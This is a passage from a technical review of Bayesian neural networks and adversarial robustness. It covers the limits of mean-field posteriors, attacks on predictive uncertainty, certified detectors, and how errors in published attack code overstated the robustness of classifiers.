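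Suppose a classifier's score has variance 0.01 at two training clusters, located at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Under a mean-field posterior, the variance anywhere between them is at most 0.02. If the label changes halfway, where the average score is zero, the mutual information there is at most about 0.004 bits. The ideal-network theorem of Gal and Smith requires more than 0.469 bits outside the neighbourhoods of the training points, so this network cannot meet the theorem's premises. A better optimiser or a different prior would not help, because the bound holds for every posterior in the mean-field family.

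HMC and the matching infinite-width Gaussian process did show higher variance between clusters in a two-dimensional regression task, so the flaw comes from the approximation.

Depth removes the restriction in principle. With two hidden layers and enough units, both families can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded, closed region. Dropout loses this ability if it also drops inputs. In practice, training still failed to find good solutions. Between the clusters, the Gaussian process often had a standard deviation about ten times that of the mean-field and dropout networks, and adding depth did not help. When Foong and colleagues started variational training from a distribution with the right uncertainty between clusters, training removed that uncertainty.

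They also used predictive variance to choose training examples from a data set on ship propulsion. The mean-field network with one hidden layer ended with an error of 0.94 when it learned from these examples, compared with 0.15 when it learned from randomly chosen ones. Choosing by variance, it never sampled many of the clusters near the centre of the data. For the Gaussian process, choosing by variance reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

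### Wide mean-field networks that ignore the data

The cancellation theorem for linear manifolds relies on the exact posterior of a very wide network. A mean-field posterior can behave entirely differently in the same limit. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that its predictions can return to those of the prior. The conditions are:

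- a fully connected network of any fixed depth, scaled so that its prior predictions stay finite as the width grows;
- independent standard normal priors on the weights;
- an odd, Lipschitz activation function, such as tanh;
- a Gaussian likelihood with constant noise;
- a fixed data set and an optimal mean-field posterior.

The proof first uses the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior to bound how far the mean and variance of the predictions can be from their prior values. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and $d$ inputs, without an output bias,

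$$|\mathbb{E}_q f(x)|\le\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/d}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\|p).$$

The proof then shows that the divergence of the optimal posterior stays below a constant that does not depend on width, so this bound shrinks to zero as the network widens. With $\|x\|^2/d=1$, a divergence of 10 and 10,000 units, the mean prediction is within 0.094 of zero, whatever the training labels are. With the divergence of 5,000 from the earlier PAC-Bayes example, a bound of 0.1 would require over two billion units. Coker and colleagues say that the bounds are too loose for networks of normal size. In experiments, the effect appears at smaller widths than the bounds imply. With training labels of $-1$ and 1, tanh networks with more than 1,000 units had mean predictions within about 0.01 of zero.

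For classification with a logistic likelihood, they prove only that the mean and variance of the score return to their prior values. For activations that are not odd functions, such as ReLU, they construct data sets where the mean does not return to the prior. Their ReLU networks still fitted the data less well as width increased.

A network that ignores its data has a constant mean prediction, so it passes any sensitivity test. Measured robustness is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the network's accuracy on clean inputs.

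### Making the prior narrower

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, ask whether a smaller prior variance makes a mean-field network more robust. If activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and the layers are independent, the averaged prediction has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\prod_l\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|$. Independence matters because, without it, the average of the product can exceed the product of the averages. They argue that the bound on the Lipschitz constant decreases when independent, zero-mean Gaussian priors become narrower.

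The second step claims that a narrower prior shrinks every posterior mean, which is false even in linear regression with two correlated features. For example, suppose $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and a nearly flat prior fits the labels with weights $(1,0)$. Reducing the prior variance to 10 changes the weights to $(0.725,0.225)$, so the second one grows. The length of the weight vector still falls, from 1 to 0.76, but the proof does not establish the corresponding result for the layers of a deep network.

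Blaas and Roberts trained small ReLU networks on 5,000 MNIST digits and attacked them with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They estimated the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm from pairs of test images, which gives only a lower bound.

| Prior variance | Clean accuracy | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.0 | 10% |
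| 0.1 | 94.5% | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 7.6 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 32.6 | 20.5% |

The narrowest prior produced a constant prediction. Among the useful networks, the one with the smallest Lipschitz constant was not the most robust. Blaas and Roberts suggest that the prior may also affect the margin between classes, which matters as much for robustness as the Lipschitz constant does.

### Larger variational networks

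Variational training has worked at scale despite these problems. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that its variational optimiser, IVON, matches or beats the standard optimiser Adam on GPT-2 and large image networks, with nearly the same amount of computation and better predictive uncertainty. This is consistent with the wide-network theorem, because the theorem assumes that the data set stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is odd.

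*VIKING* (2025) uses a variational family that allows dependence between weights. On an image classifier with 21.7 million parameters, it performed better than IVON but was less well calibrated. Neither accuracy nor calibration on ordinary test images measures how wide a posterior is in directions that those images do not test.

Initialization can determine that width. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) initializes the mean-field posterior of its sleep-scoring networks at a MAP estimate, with a variance of 0.0001 for every weight. If training leaves the variances of unused weights near that value, the 100 unused inputs in the earlier example add a standard deviation of only 0.05 to each unit. The network then responds to noise in those inputs much like a point estimate, even if its prior is wide.

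### Checks before relying on a theorem

Before anyone applies a theorem about exact inference to $q$, three checks can expose a mismatch between $q$ and the true posterior.

1. **Variance along unused directions.** Find the principal components along which the training inputs vary least, using image patches for a convolutional layer. Compare the spread of the sampled first-layer weights along them with the prior's. If it matches a prior standard deviation of $\alpha$, noise of standard deviation $s$ in $k$ such directions adds about $s\alpha\sqrt k$ to each unit. If it is close to zero, the prediction will largely ignore the noise, but the uncertainty will not reveal it. Then add equal noise along the least and most variable components, and record both accuracy and uncertainty.

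2. **Uncertainty between clusters.** Compute the variance at evenly spaced points on lines between training examples from different classes. Foong and colleagues used 300 points on one line and divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the network's at each. A ratio far above 1 means that the network is overconfident there. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a mean-field or dropout posterior, the theorems already limit the variance on many of these lines.

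3. **Agreement with HMC on a small model.** Keep the prior, likelihood and activation function, and compare means, variances and the response to noise. Clean accuracy is not enough: the three MNIST networks of Izmailov and colleagues were within 0.6 points of each other on clean digits but up to 27 points apart under Gaussian noise. About 100 HMC samples gave nearly the same accuracies as 1,200 in most of their tests, and a run for the fully connected network took about an hour and a half on an eight-core accelerator. The comparison should cover several widths, because a mean-field posterior can fit a narrow network and drift towards the prior in a wide one. Close agreement supports applying theorems about the exact posterior, but it is no evidence of robustness, since the HMC network was the most sensitive of the three to Gaussian noise.

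## Keeping the uncertainty estimate stable under attack

The detection claim depends on the uncertainty at the perturbed input, so it fails if an attacker can lower that uncertainty while the answer is wrong. An attacker can also raise the uncertainty of correct answers until the system rejects them or sends them all to a human reviewer.

### Attacks on the uncertainty

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, describe both dangers with one quantity. An over-confidence attack looks for the allowed perturbation with the lowest uncertainty, and an under-confidence attack for the one with the highest. The difference is the uncertainty span of the input:

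$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}U(x+\delta)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}U(x+\delta).$$

Ledda and colleagues use total entropy for $U$ and search with projected gradient descent. Their over-confidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and their under-confidence attack pushes all class probabilities towards the same value. Neither attack requires the true label or a change in the predicted one. They also describe an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the confidence of wrong answers and lowers that of correct ones. This attack keeps every predicted label the same, so a test that measures only accuracy would not detect it.

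The over-confidence attack reinforces whatever label the network already predicts, so it can miss a confident wrong answer. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, and perturbations can shift it between 0.10 and 0.70. Reinforcing the current label raises the probability to 0.70, which lowers the entropy only to 0.61 nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). At 0.10 the label is wrong and the entropy is 0.33 nats. To test a detection claim, an attack has to search for low entropy among the wrong labels.

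### From a probability bound to an entropy bound

A certificate that bounds the class probabilities also bounds the entropy. If the probability of one of two classes provably stays between 0.80 and 0.95, the entropy stays between 0.20 and 0.50 nats, and no allowed perturbation can raise the entropy above a rejection threshold of 0.60.

With more classes, a lower limit on the top probability guarantees less, because the remaining probability can spread over many labels. If the top class has probability at least $l\ge0.5$ and there are $C$ classes, the entropy is at most

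$$h(l)+(1-l)\ln(C-1),\qquad h(l)=-l\ln l-(1-l)\ln(1-l).$$

For $l=0.80$ and ten classes, this is 0.94 nats. Keeping the entropy below 0.60 takes a top probability of about 0.89.

A proof that the entropy stays below 0.60 nats in the whole ball around $x$ also proves that the label stays the same there. If a continuous prediction changes its label between two inputs, two classes must tie for the highest probability somewhere on the line between them. Neither can exceed 0.5 at that point, so the entropy there is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats.

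An upper bound on total entropy is also an upper bound on mutual information. Lower bounds don't carry over, because total entropy can be high when mutual information is zero, as it was for the ambiguous photograph from earlier. A detector based on mutual information therefore needs its own lower bound.

Output bounds for BNNs can serve both purposes. Wicker and colleagues give bounds for two traffic-sign images under L∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. For a real speed-limit sign, the probability of the correct class is at least 0.81, so the entropy is at most 0.49 nats. For a nonsense sign, the upper bounds of both classes are below 0.75, so the entropy is at least 0.56 nats. A classifier that rejects inputs with entropy above 0.55 nats would therefore accept every perturbed version of the speed-limit sign and reject every perturbed version of the nonsense sign. However, the 0.81 bound is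 doubtful because of the problem described earlier with weight boxes that hold too little of the posterior.

### Certifying confidence with noise

Randomised smoothing gives an upper limit on an average probability $p$ as well as the earlier lower limit. With noise of standard deviation $s$ and a perturbation of L2 length $r$, the average stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/s)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/s)$.

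For $s=0.25$, an average of 0.893 stays between 0.80 and 0.95 for all perturbations up to length 0.10.

The lower limit gives a different radius for each kind of guarantee. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one has an average probability of 0.95, and the system rejects inputs with an entropy above 0.60 nats. It then rejects an input when the average probability of the correct class is between 0.29 and 0.71.

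| Guarantee | Lower limit needed | Radius for $s=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer stays accepted | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| The label stays correct | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| The system rejects any wrong label | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Detection thus holds over a larger radius than label stability, because the probability can fall below one half as long as it stays in the rejected range. The factor in front of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ was also 0.25 in the earlier mean-field example with random first-layer weights, so the same radii apply to that example's posterior predictive mean under the same strict conditions.

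These limits use only the average and can be much too cautious. If a network outputs 0.8 for practically every noisy copy, shifting the noise cannot change the average, but for $r=s$ the formula allows it to fall to 0.44. Applying the smoothing bound separately to each confidence level $t$ removes this slack. With $g$ for the output on a noisy copy,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x+\delta)]\ge\int_0^1\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr(g(x)>t)\big)-\frac rs\Big)dt,$$

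which gives 0.8 in this example. Either way, the guarantee covers only the smoothed predictor.

### Calibration and prediction sets

Limits on individual confidences also limit how badly an attack can damage calibration. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with 90 percent confidence and 90 of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a certificate keeps every label fixed and every confidence between 0.80 and 0.95, the worst attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions to 0.80 and raises that of wrong ones to 0.95. The average gap between confidence and accuracy then rises from 0 to $0.9\times0.20+0.1\times0.95=0.275$, though accuracy is still 90 percent. The mean squared error of the confidences rises from 0.09 to 0.126. No attack within the certified limits can raise either measure further, but a gap of 0.275 is large for intervals this narrow.

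Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a confidence. In its simplest form, it computes a score for each held-out example, such as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. It then chooses a threshold $t$ so that about 90 percent of the scores are at most $t$. For a new input, it returns every label with a score of at most $t$. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90 percent.

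An attack breaks this assumption. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) note in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that conformal methods may become unreliable under adversarial perturbations, which has motivated robust variants. One way to restore the guarantee is to replace each label's score with a proven lower bound on that score over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the received input. The clean input is among them, so the bound cannot exceed the clean input's score, and any label that the ordinary method would accept for the clean input remains in the set. The argument works for any model whose scores have such bounds, including a BNN with certified outputs, and for any radius at which the bounds hold.

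The robust method returns larger sets. With $t=0.6$, the ordinary method returns every label with probability at least 0.40. If an attacker can change probabilities by up to 0.15, the robust method must return every label with probability at least 0.25, so an image with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets two labels instead of one. If the possible change reaches 0.40, the set always contains every label. The 90 percent figure is also an average over inputs, so a set with a single label can still be wrong.

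### Whether adversarial training protects the uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training already protects the entropy. Their analysis covers two classes and unlimited data. If class A has true probability $z$ at some input, standard training leads the network to output $z$. Under attack, suppose an adversary can always shift the output by $\beta$ in the harmful direction. The training loss is then

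$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and the output $\alpha$ that minimises it is $z-\beta(2z-1)$. For $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the output falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident.

They conclude that such a network resists both attacks. Its entropy starts higher, so an attacker has to reduce it more to reach a given low value. Its labels are also harder to change, so an attacker can push fewer inputs to the decision boundary, the only place where entropy reaches its maximum when there are two classes.

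The theorem compares entropies only on clean inputs, takes $\beta$ as given, and does not bound the uncertainty span. A stable label is also weak protection against an under-confidence attack, which can bring entropy close to its maximum of 0.6931 nats without changing the label. A probability of 0.51, for example, has an entropy of 0.6929 nats. Higher initial entropy can also make unnecessary rejections easier to cause. In the example, lowering the robust network's output by another 0.1 raises its entropy to 0.59 nats, while the same shift raises the standard network's only to 0.50.

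The experiments cover 23 adversarially trained image classifiers with fixed weights. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. This range excludes one model, with a span of 0.15, that Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its gradients may misdirect the attack. Accuracy under attack predicted the span poorly. The network with a span of 0.34 kept 52 percent accuracy, and the one with a span of 0.92 kept 64 percent.

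All 23 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the direct comparison with standard training comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The average span was 2.64 nats for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so training may not account for all of this large difference.

Ledda and colleagues then used the over-confidence attack to lower the entropy of images from classes that their six test networks had never seen. Before the attack, an unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a familiar one about 82 to 84 percent of the time. After the attack, this fell to between 64 and 68 percent in five networks and to 35 percent in the sixth, where unfamiliar images usually had lower entropy than familiar ones. These results concern total entropy, because networks with fixed weights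 have no epistemic uncertainty to attack. Ledda and colleagues leave Bayesian networks to future work.

### Evidential adversarial training

A useful detector needs higher uncertainty for wrong answers than for correct ones. A small uncertainty span does not guarantee this, because a network that has the same entropy everywhere has a span of zero. Sournac and colleagues test for this difference with selective classification, in which a system answers only when its entropy is below a threshold. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all possible acceptance rates, so lower is better.

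Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) makes the network output one number $\alpha_c\ge1$ per class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Its mean is $\alpha_c/S$, where $S=\sum_c\alpha_c$, and a larger $S$ makes it more concentrated. During training, an attacker searches for the perturbation that changes $\log\alpha$ the most, as measured by a variant of the KL divergence, and the loss penalises that change.

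The supporting lemmas prove that if no component of $\log\alpha$ changes by more than $\rho$, each class probability changes by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For example, if one of two classes has probability 0.9 and $\rho=0.5$, the probability of the other can rise from 0.10 to at most 0.27. The entropy then stays below 0.59 nats, and the input is still accepted at a threshold of 0.60. But training only reduces the largest change that a gradient search finds. This does not prove that any value of $\rho$ bounds every change, so the trained network has no certificate.

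The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation and AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. IKL-AT is a recent method that keeps clean and attacked predictions close. With an error rate of $e$, even a perfect ranking of errors has an AUGRC of $e^2/2$. The last column shows how far each AUGRC is above this minimum.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Part due to imperfect ranking |
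|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.6 points |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 1.7 points |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

IKL-AT makes fewer errors than ordinary adversarial training but is worse at ranking them by uncertainty, which supports Sournac and colleagues' warning that gains in robust accuracy can come with poorer uncertainty estimates. EV-AT also makes fewer errors than ordinary adversarial training, and ranks them about as well. It had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average AUGRC of the methods compared, across clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation.

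An ablation casts some doubt on the explanation. When training used an ordinary attack on the label instead of the attack on $\log\alpha$, AUGRC fell slightly, from 6.7 to 6.4 percent, with nearly the same accuracy. The alignment penalty matters, but attacking $\log\alpha$ during training may not. AutoAttack searches for wrong labels, not for confident ones, so AUGRC could be worse against an attacker who also lowers the entropy. The rejection rule uses only the entropy of the mean, so doubling every $\alpha_c$ makes the Dirichlet distribution more concentrated without changing which inputs the system rejects. The results therefore do not test whether $S$ measures epistemic uncertainty.

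### Detectors with a guarantee

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove a detection claim for classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant $L$. Let the margin $m(z)$ be the highest class score at $z$ minus the second highest. Suppose an attack changes the label from A to B. Score A exceeds score B by at least $m(x)$ at the clean input, and B exceeds A by at least $m(x+\delta)$ at the attacked one. The difference between the two scores can change by at most $\sqrt2L\|\delta\|$ in the L2 norm, and so

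$$m(x+\delta)\le\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|-m(x).$$

The detector has no access to the clean margin, but that margin cannot be negative. Rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ therefore catches every successful attack of length up to $\varepsilon$, whatever method the attacker uses.

The same reasoning gives a detection theorem for a two-class BNN. If the posterior predictive mean has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the label, the predicted probability after the attack lies within $L\varepsilon$ of one half. Its entropy is then at least $h(\tfrac12+L\varepsilon)$. For $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, rejecting every input with entropy of 0.61 nats or more catches all such attacks. The proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of the posterior predictive mean, so the theorem still holds if all sampled networks are identical.

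The detectors wrongly reject some clean inputs. The second column of the table gives the false-positive rates that Zhang and colleagues report on SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. An ordinary VGG16 network has no useful global constant, so they estimate a local one from the received input and a perturbed copy of it. The guarantee then covers only attacks for which this estimate is large enough. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks that the faster of their two detectors both rejected and formally certified.

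| L2 radius | Clean inputs rejected, SortNet | Clean inputs rejected, VGG16 | Certified, ordinary attack | Certified, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 24.0% |

At a radius of 0.5, a detector that used SortNet's own certified radius rejected 86 percent of clean inputs, while the new test rejected 58.5 percent. An input passes the new test exactly when the usual Lipschitz certificate guarantees its label within $\varepsilon$, so the difference must come from how the two methods compute the radius. The theorem's factor of $\sqrt2$ is valid if the whole vector of scores changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$ in the L2 norm. If this limit holds only for each score separately, the factor is 2, and a detector that uses $\sqrt2$ can miss attacks.

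In tests on VGG16, the detector rejected every successful attack, including those that maximised the wrong class's margin to evade it. However, the certified share fell from 76.4 to 9.0 percent, so the proof covered few of the evasive attacks. Estimating the constant from several perturbed copies raised the certified share to 98 percent, but it required more computation and led the detector to reject a few more clean inputs. Checking the certificate's condition requires the clean input, which a deployed detector never receives. Researchers can compute the certified share in an experiment, but a user cannot tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular input.

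Adversarial training makes the detectors more practical because it enlarges the margins of clean inputs. On VGG16, at a radius of 0.5, it reduced the share of clean inputs that the second detector rejected from 93.6 to 32.2 percent, while the detector still caught more than 99 percent of successful attacks.

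## Testing a claimed link with attacks

Few variational networks have a useful certificate, so most claims about their uncertainty and robustness rest on experiments. The results depend heavily on the attack, and a small coding error can make a fragile network look almost perfectly robust.

### Early detectors and how they failed

The detection claim began with the assumption that adversarial perturbations push images off the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that they must, because they change the network's label but not what a person sees. They expected a Bayesian model to be less certain off the manifold, so they ran a dropout network 50 times on each image and used the variance of its outputs to flag attacks, together with an estimate of how closely the image's features resembled those of the training images.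 On MNIST, the combined detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean or noisy one about 93 percent of the time.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reports that predictive entropy also separated attacked images from clean ones, but cautions that adversarial inputs need much more research. That year, Rawat and colleagues claimed good detection with four Bayesian methods but, as Feng and colleagues point out, tested only the single-step gradient sign attack on MNIST. In a 2018 paper separate from the one containing their theorem about ideal networks, Smith and Gal extended the claim to stronger attacks on photographs of cats and dogs.

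By then, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had attacked the dropout detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. With 30 runs per image, it caught 96 percent of simple attacks on MNIST, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75 percent on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then treated "detected" as an extra class and searched for images that avoided that class, but the detector still caught 60 percent.

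Carlini and Wagner's first attack had limited success, which could have been mistaken for partial robustness. They found that its combined objective guided gradient descent poorly. They then used a different attack, which broke the detector.

They also explained why another detector worked only on MNIST. It flagged images with unusual weight on the principal components along which the training images hardly vary. These components consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in clean digits but not in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The same problem could affect a BNN, since an exact posterior is most uncertain about pixels that never vary in training. A detector may therefore succeed on MNIST only because the attacks change the border pixels.

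In 2018, Grosse and colleagues attacked both the labels and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. Feng and colleagues credit them with first showing that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection, although the classifier was not a neural network.

### Classification under attack

Feng and colleagues tested four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last method optimises a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights. They used a four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, a larger standard network. HMC was feasible only for the four-layer network, which has about 100,000 weights.

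The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. Each attack step used the loss of a prediction averaged over ten draws, and the final prediction was averaged over 100. The L∞ limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, all common choices in robustness research. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for the small network on the other datasets.

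| Inference method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1 step | MNIST, 40 steps | FashionMNIST, 40 steps | CIFAR-10, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

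Every network did worse than random guessing under the 40-step attack, and the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one. The single-step results on MNIST ranged from 2.6 to 41.9 percent, but these differences disappeared under the 40-step attack. At smaller attack radii, accuracy varied with the random seed and training settings, and Feng and colleagues again found no clear advantage for the Bayesian networks.

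The appendix describes an HMC run on 10,000 training digits that reached about 96 percent clean accuracy, but the main results give 99.3 percent, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Detecting attacked and foreign images

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the images with the highest total entropy, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent. Suppose that the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so at a rejection rate $r$ below one half the accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$, and afterwards it is 1. The average is

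$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+\frac12=\frac{1+\ln2}{2}\approx0.85.$$

Random rejection scores 0.50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores about 0.15. Feng and colleagues give the highest and lowest possible scores as 0.875 and 0.125 because they treat accuracy as a linear function of the rejection rate.

The test with foreign data mixes familiar images with images from another data set, and every answer on the foreign images counts as wrong. The attacker changes only the foreign images and tries to lower their entropy. These are the scores for the small network on MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the foreign data.

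| Inference method | Gaussian noise | Attack on the label | Attack on label, then entropy | Foreign images | Foreign images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 100% | 63% | 60% | 84% | 47% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 25% | 27% | 84% | 20% |
| Mean-field | 100% | 35% | 20% | 84% | 18% |
| Function-space | 99% | 39% | 18% | 84% | 15% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, equal to the attack limit. Over 784 pixels, its typical length is 8.4, which is also the attack's maximum length. Random noise thus did almost no damage, although adversarial perturbations of the same size ruined the detector. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, noise also lowered performance by less than one point. The main exception was ResNet-18 on MNIST, where noise raised the dropout network's average log loss from 0.00 to 2.34, a sign of confident mistakes.

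An attack designed only to produce a wrong label can also defeat the detector. The loss $-\log p$ keeps growing as the probability $p$ of the correct label approaches zero, so an attack with many steps often continues until the network is confident in another label, which lowers the entropy. A single step rarely gets that far. It left the uncertainty of attacked images above that of clean ones, and scores on MNIST stayed between 75 and 89 percent. This could explain why detection looked promising in papers that tested only single-step attacks.

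Feng and colleagues conclude that all four methods failed, but the HMC network on MNIST detected attacks better than chance. Under the two-stage attack, its score was about 30 percent of the way from random to perfect detection. On FashionMNIST, the HMC score was 41 percent, which is below chance.

For CIFAR-10, the foreign images were photographs of house numbers. The scores were 73 to 78 percent under a single-step attack and about 15 percent under the 40-step attack. At 15 percent, the detector rejects almost every familiar image before it rejects a foreign one.

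### How fragile networks passed earlier tests

Feng and colleagues also re-examined the published code behind earlier claims. Their largest corrections were to the MNIST experiments of Carbone and colleagues and the 2022 follow-up by Bortolussi and colleagues.

| Posterior | 1 step, reported | 1 step, corrected | 40 steps, reported | 40 steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
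| Variational | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the reported results, both networks were slightly more accurate under the 40-step attack than under the one-step attack. This is a warning sign, because the 40-step attack should do more damage.

One cause was applying softmax twice. A BNN outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is written for raw scores and applies its own softmax. The second softmax makes the probabilities more uniform. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the correct label becomes $e/(e+9)\approx0.23$, and the loss can range only from 1.46 to 2.46, instead of from zero upwards. A loss near 1.46 on images that the network classifies correctly with near certainty is therefore a sign of this error.

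Numerical overflow was another cause. The networks produced very large scores, and if the top score exceeds the others by 120, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of every other class to zero. The gradient is then zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. A sign of this error is a large share of test images with a gradient of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, which reduces a gap of 120 to 1.2, and then tested the attacked images on the original network.

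The attack also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction. As in the earlier example with networks A and B, this can point the attack in the wrong direction, because networks that already give the correct label almost no probability dominate the average. If the loss of the averaged prediction stalls or falls during the attack while the networks' average loss rises, the attack is following the wrong objective.

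Carbone and colleagues define their attack this way in the paper, so the averaging was a deliberate choice rather than a coding error.

A 2021 paper by Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed a training penalty to make BNNs more robust. Their evaluation attacked a single randomly sampled network, although the deployed prediction averages many. A sharp fall in accuracy when the attack uses more sampled networks suggests this error, and Däubener and Fischer measured that effect systematically. The step size was also at least 10,000, although each pixel could change by at most 0.16 or 0.3. Every step therefore pushed pixels to the edge of their allowed range, and the attack could not search the interior. With an L∞ limit of 0.16, correcting the attack lowered accuracy from 44.2 to 24.0 percent with one step and from 11.4 to 4.2 percent with 15 steps.

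Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment had a different problem, caused by batch normalisation. This step rescales a network's activations, using the current batch's statistics in training and fixed statistics afterwards. Their code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The network therefore rescaled each group by that group's own statistics, which could help the detector tell the groups apart. A simple test is to change the other images in a batch. If an image's uncertainty changes, it depends on the batch statistics as well as the image.

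The noisy images were also faulty. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which erased most of the picture. The clipped images all looked alike and had very low epistemic uncertainty, so the detector accepted them and rejected both clean and attacked images. This made the results look better than they were. With the errors fixed, neither total nor epistemic uncertainty detected attacks better than chance. A stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then lowered the uncertainty, reduced accuracy to 2 percent.

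Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the 2021 code of Wicker and colleagues. With that code, an HMC network had 40 percent accuracy under attack on FashionMNIST, where Feng and colleagues would expect about 6 percent. These errors do not affect the certificates in the 2021 paper, because the certificates do not depend on an attack.

Carbone and colleagues expected the cancellation of gradients to give "considerable protection" outside the theoretical limit too, but the corrected results contradict this for the networks tested. They also cast doubt on the same paper's survey of thousands of networks, which found that more accurate BNNs were more robust. If the survey used the same attack code, the more accurate networks may only have seemed more robust because they had larger scores and more vanishing gradients. The 2025 journal version of the follow-up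 paper still reports robustness in its experiments.

### Newer attacks and adversarially trained networks

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* confirms the weakness with much smaller perturbations. It attacked a small variational network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. Images of the letters A to J served as foreign data. An attack of L2 length 0.5, about a seventeenth of the length Feng and colleagues allowed, raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising the letters as foreign. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but an attack of the same length also nearly removed the difference between digits and letters.

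The paper also tested attackers with limited knowledge, using a small BNN that predicts wine quality. An attacker who had the training data but did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. With only a third of the data, the attack was weaker but still effective. Keeping the posterior secret therefore offered little protection in this test.

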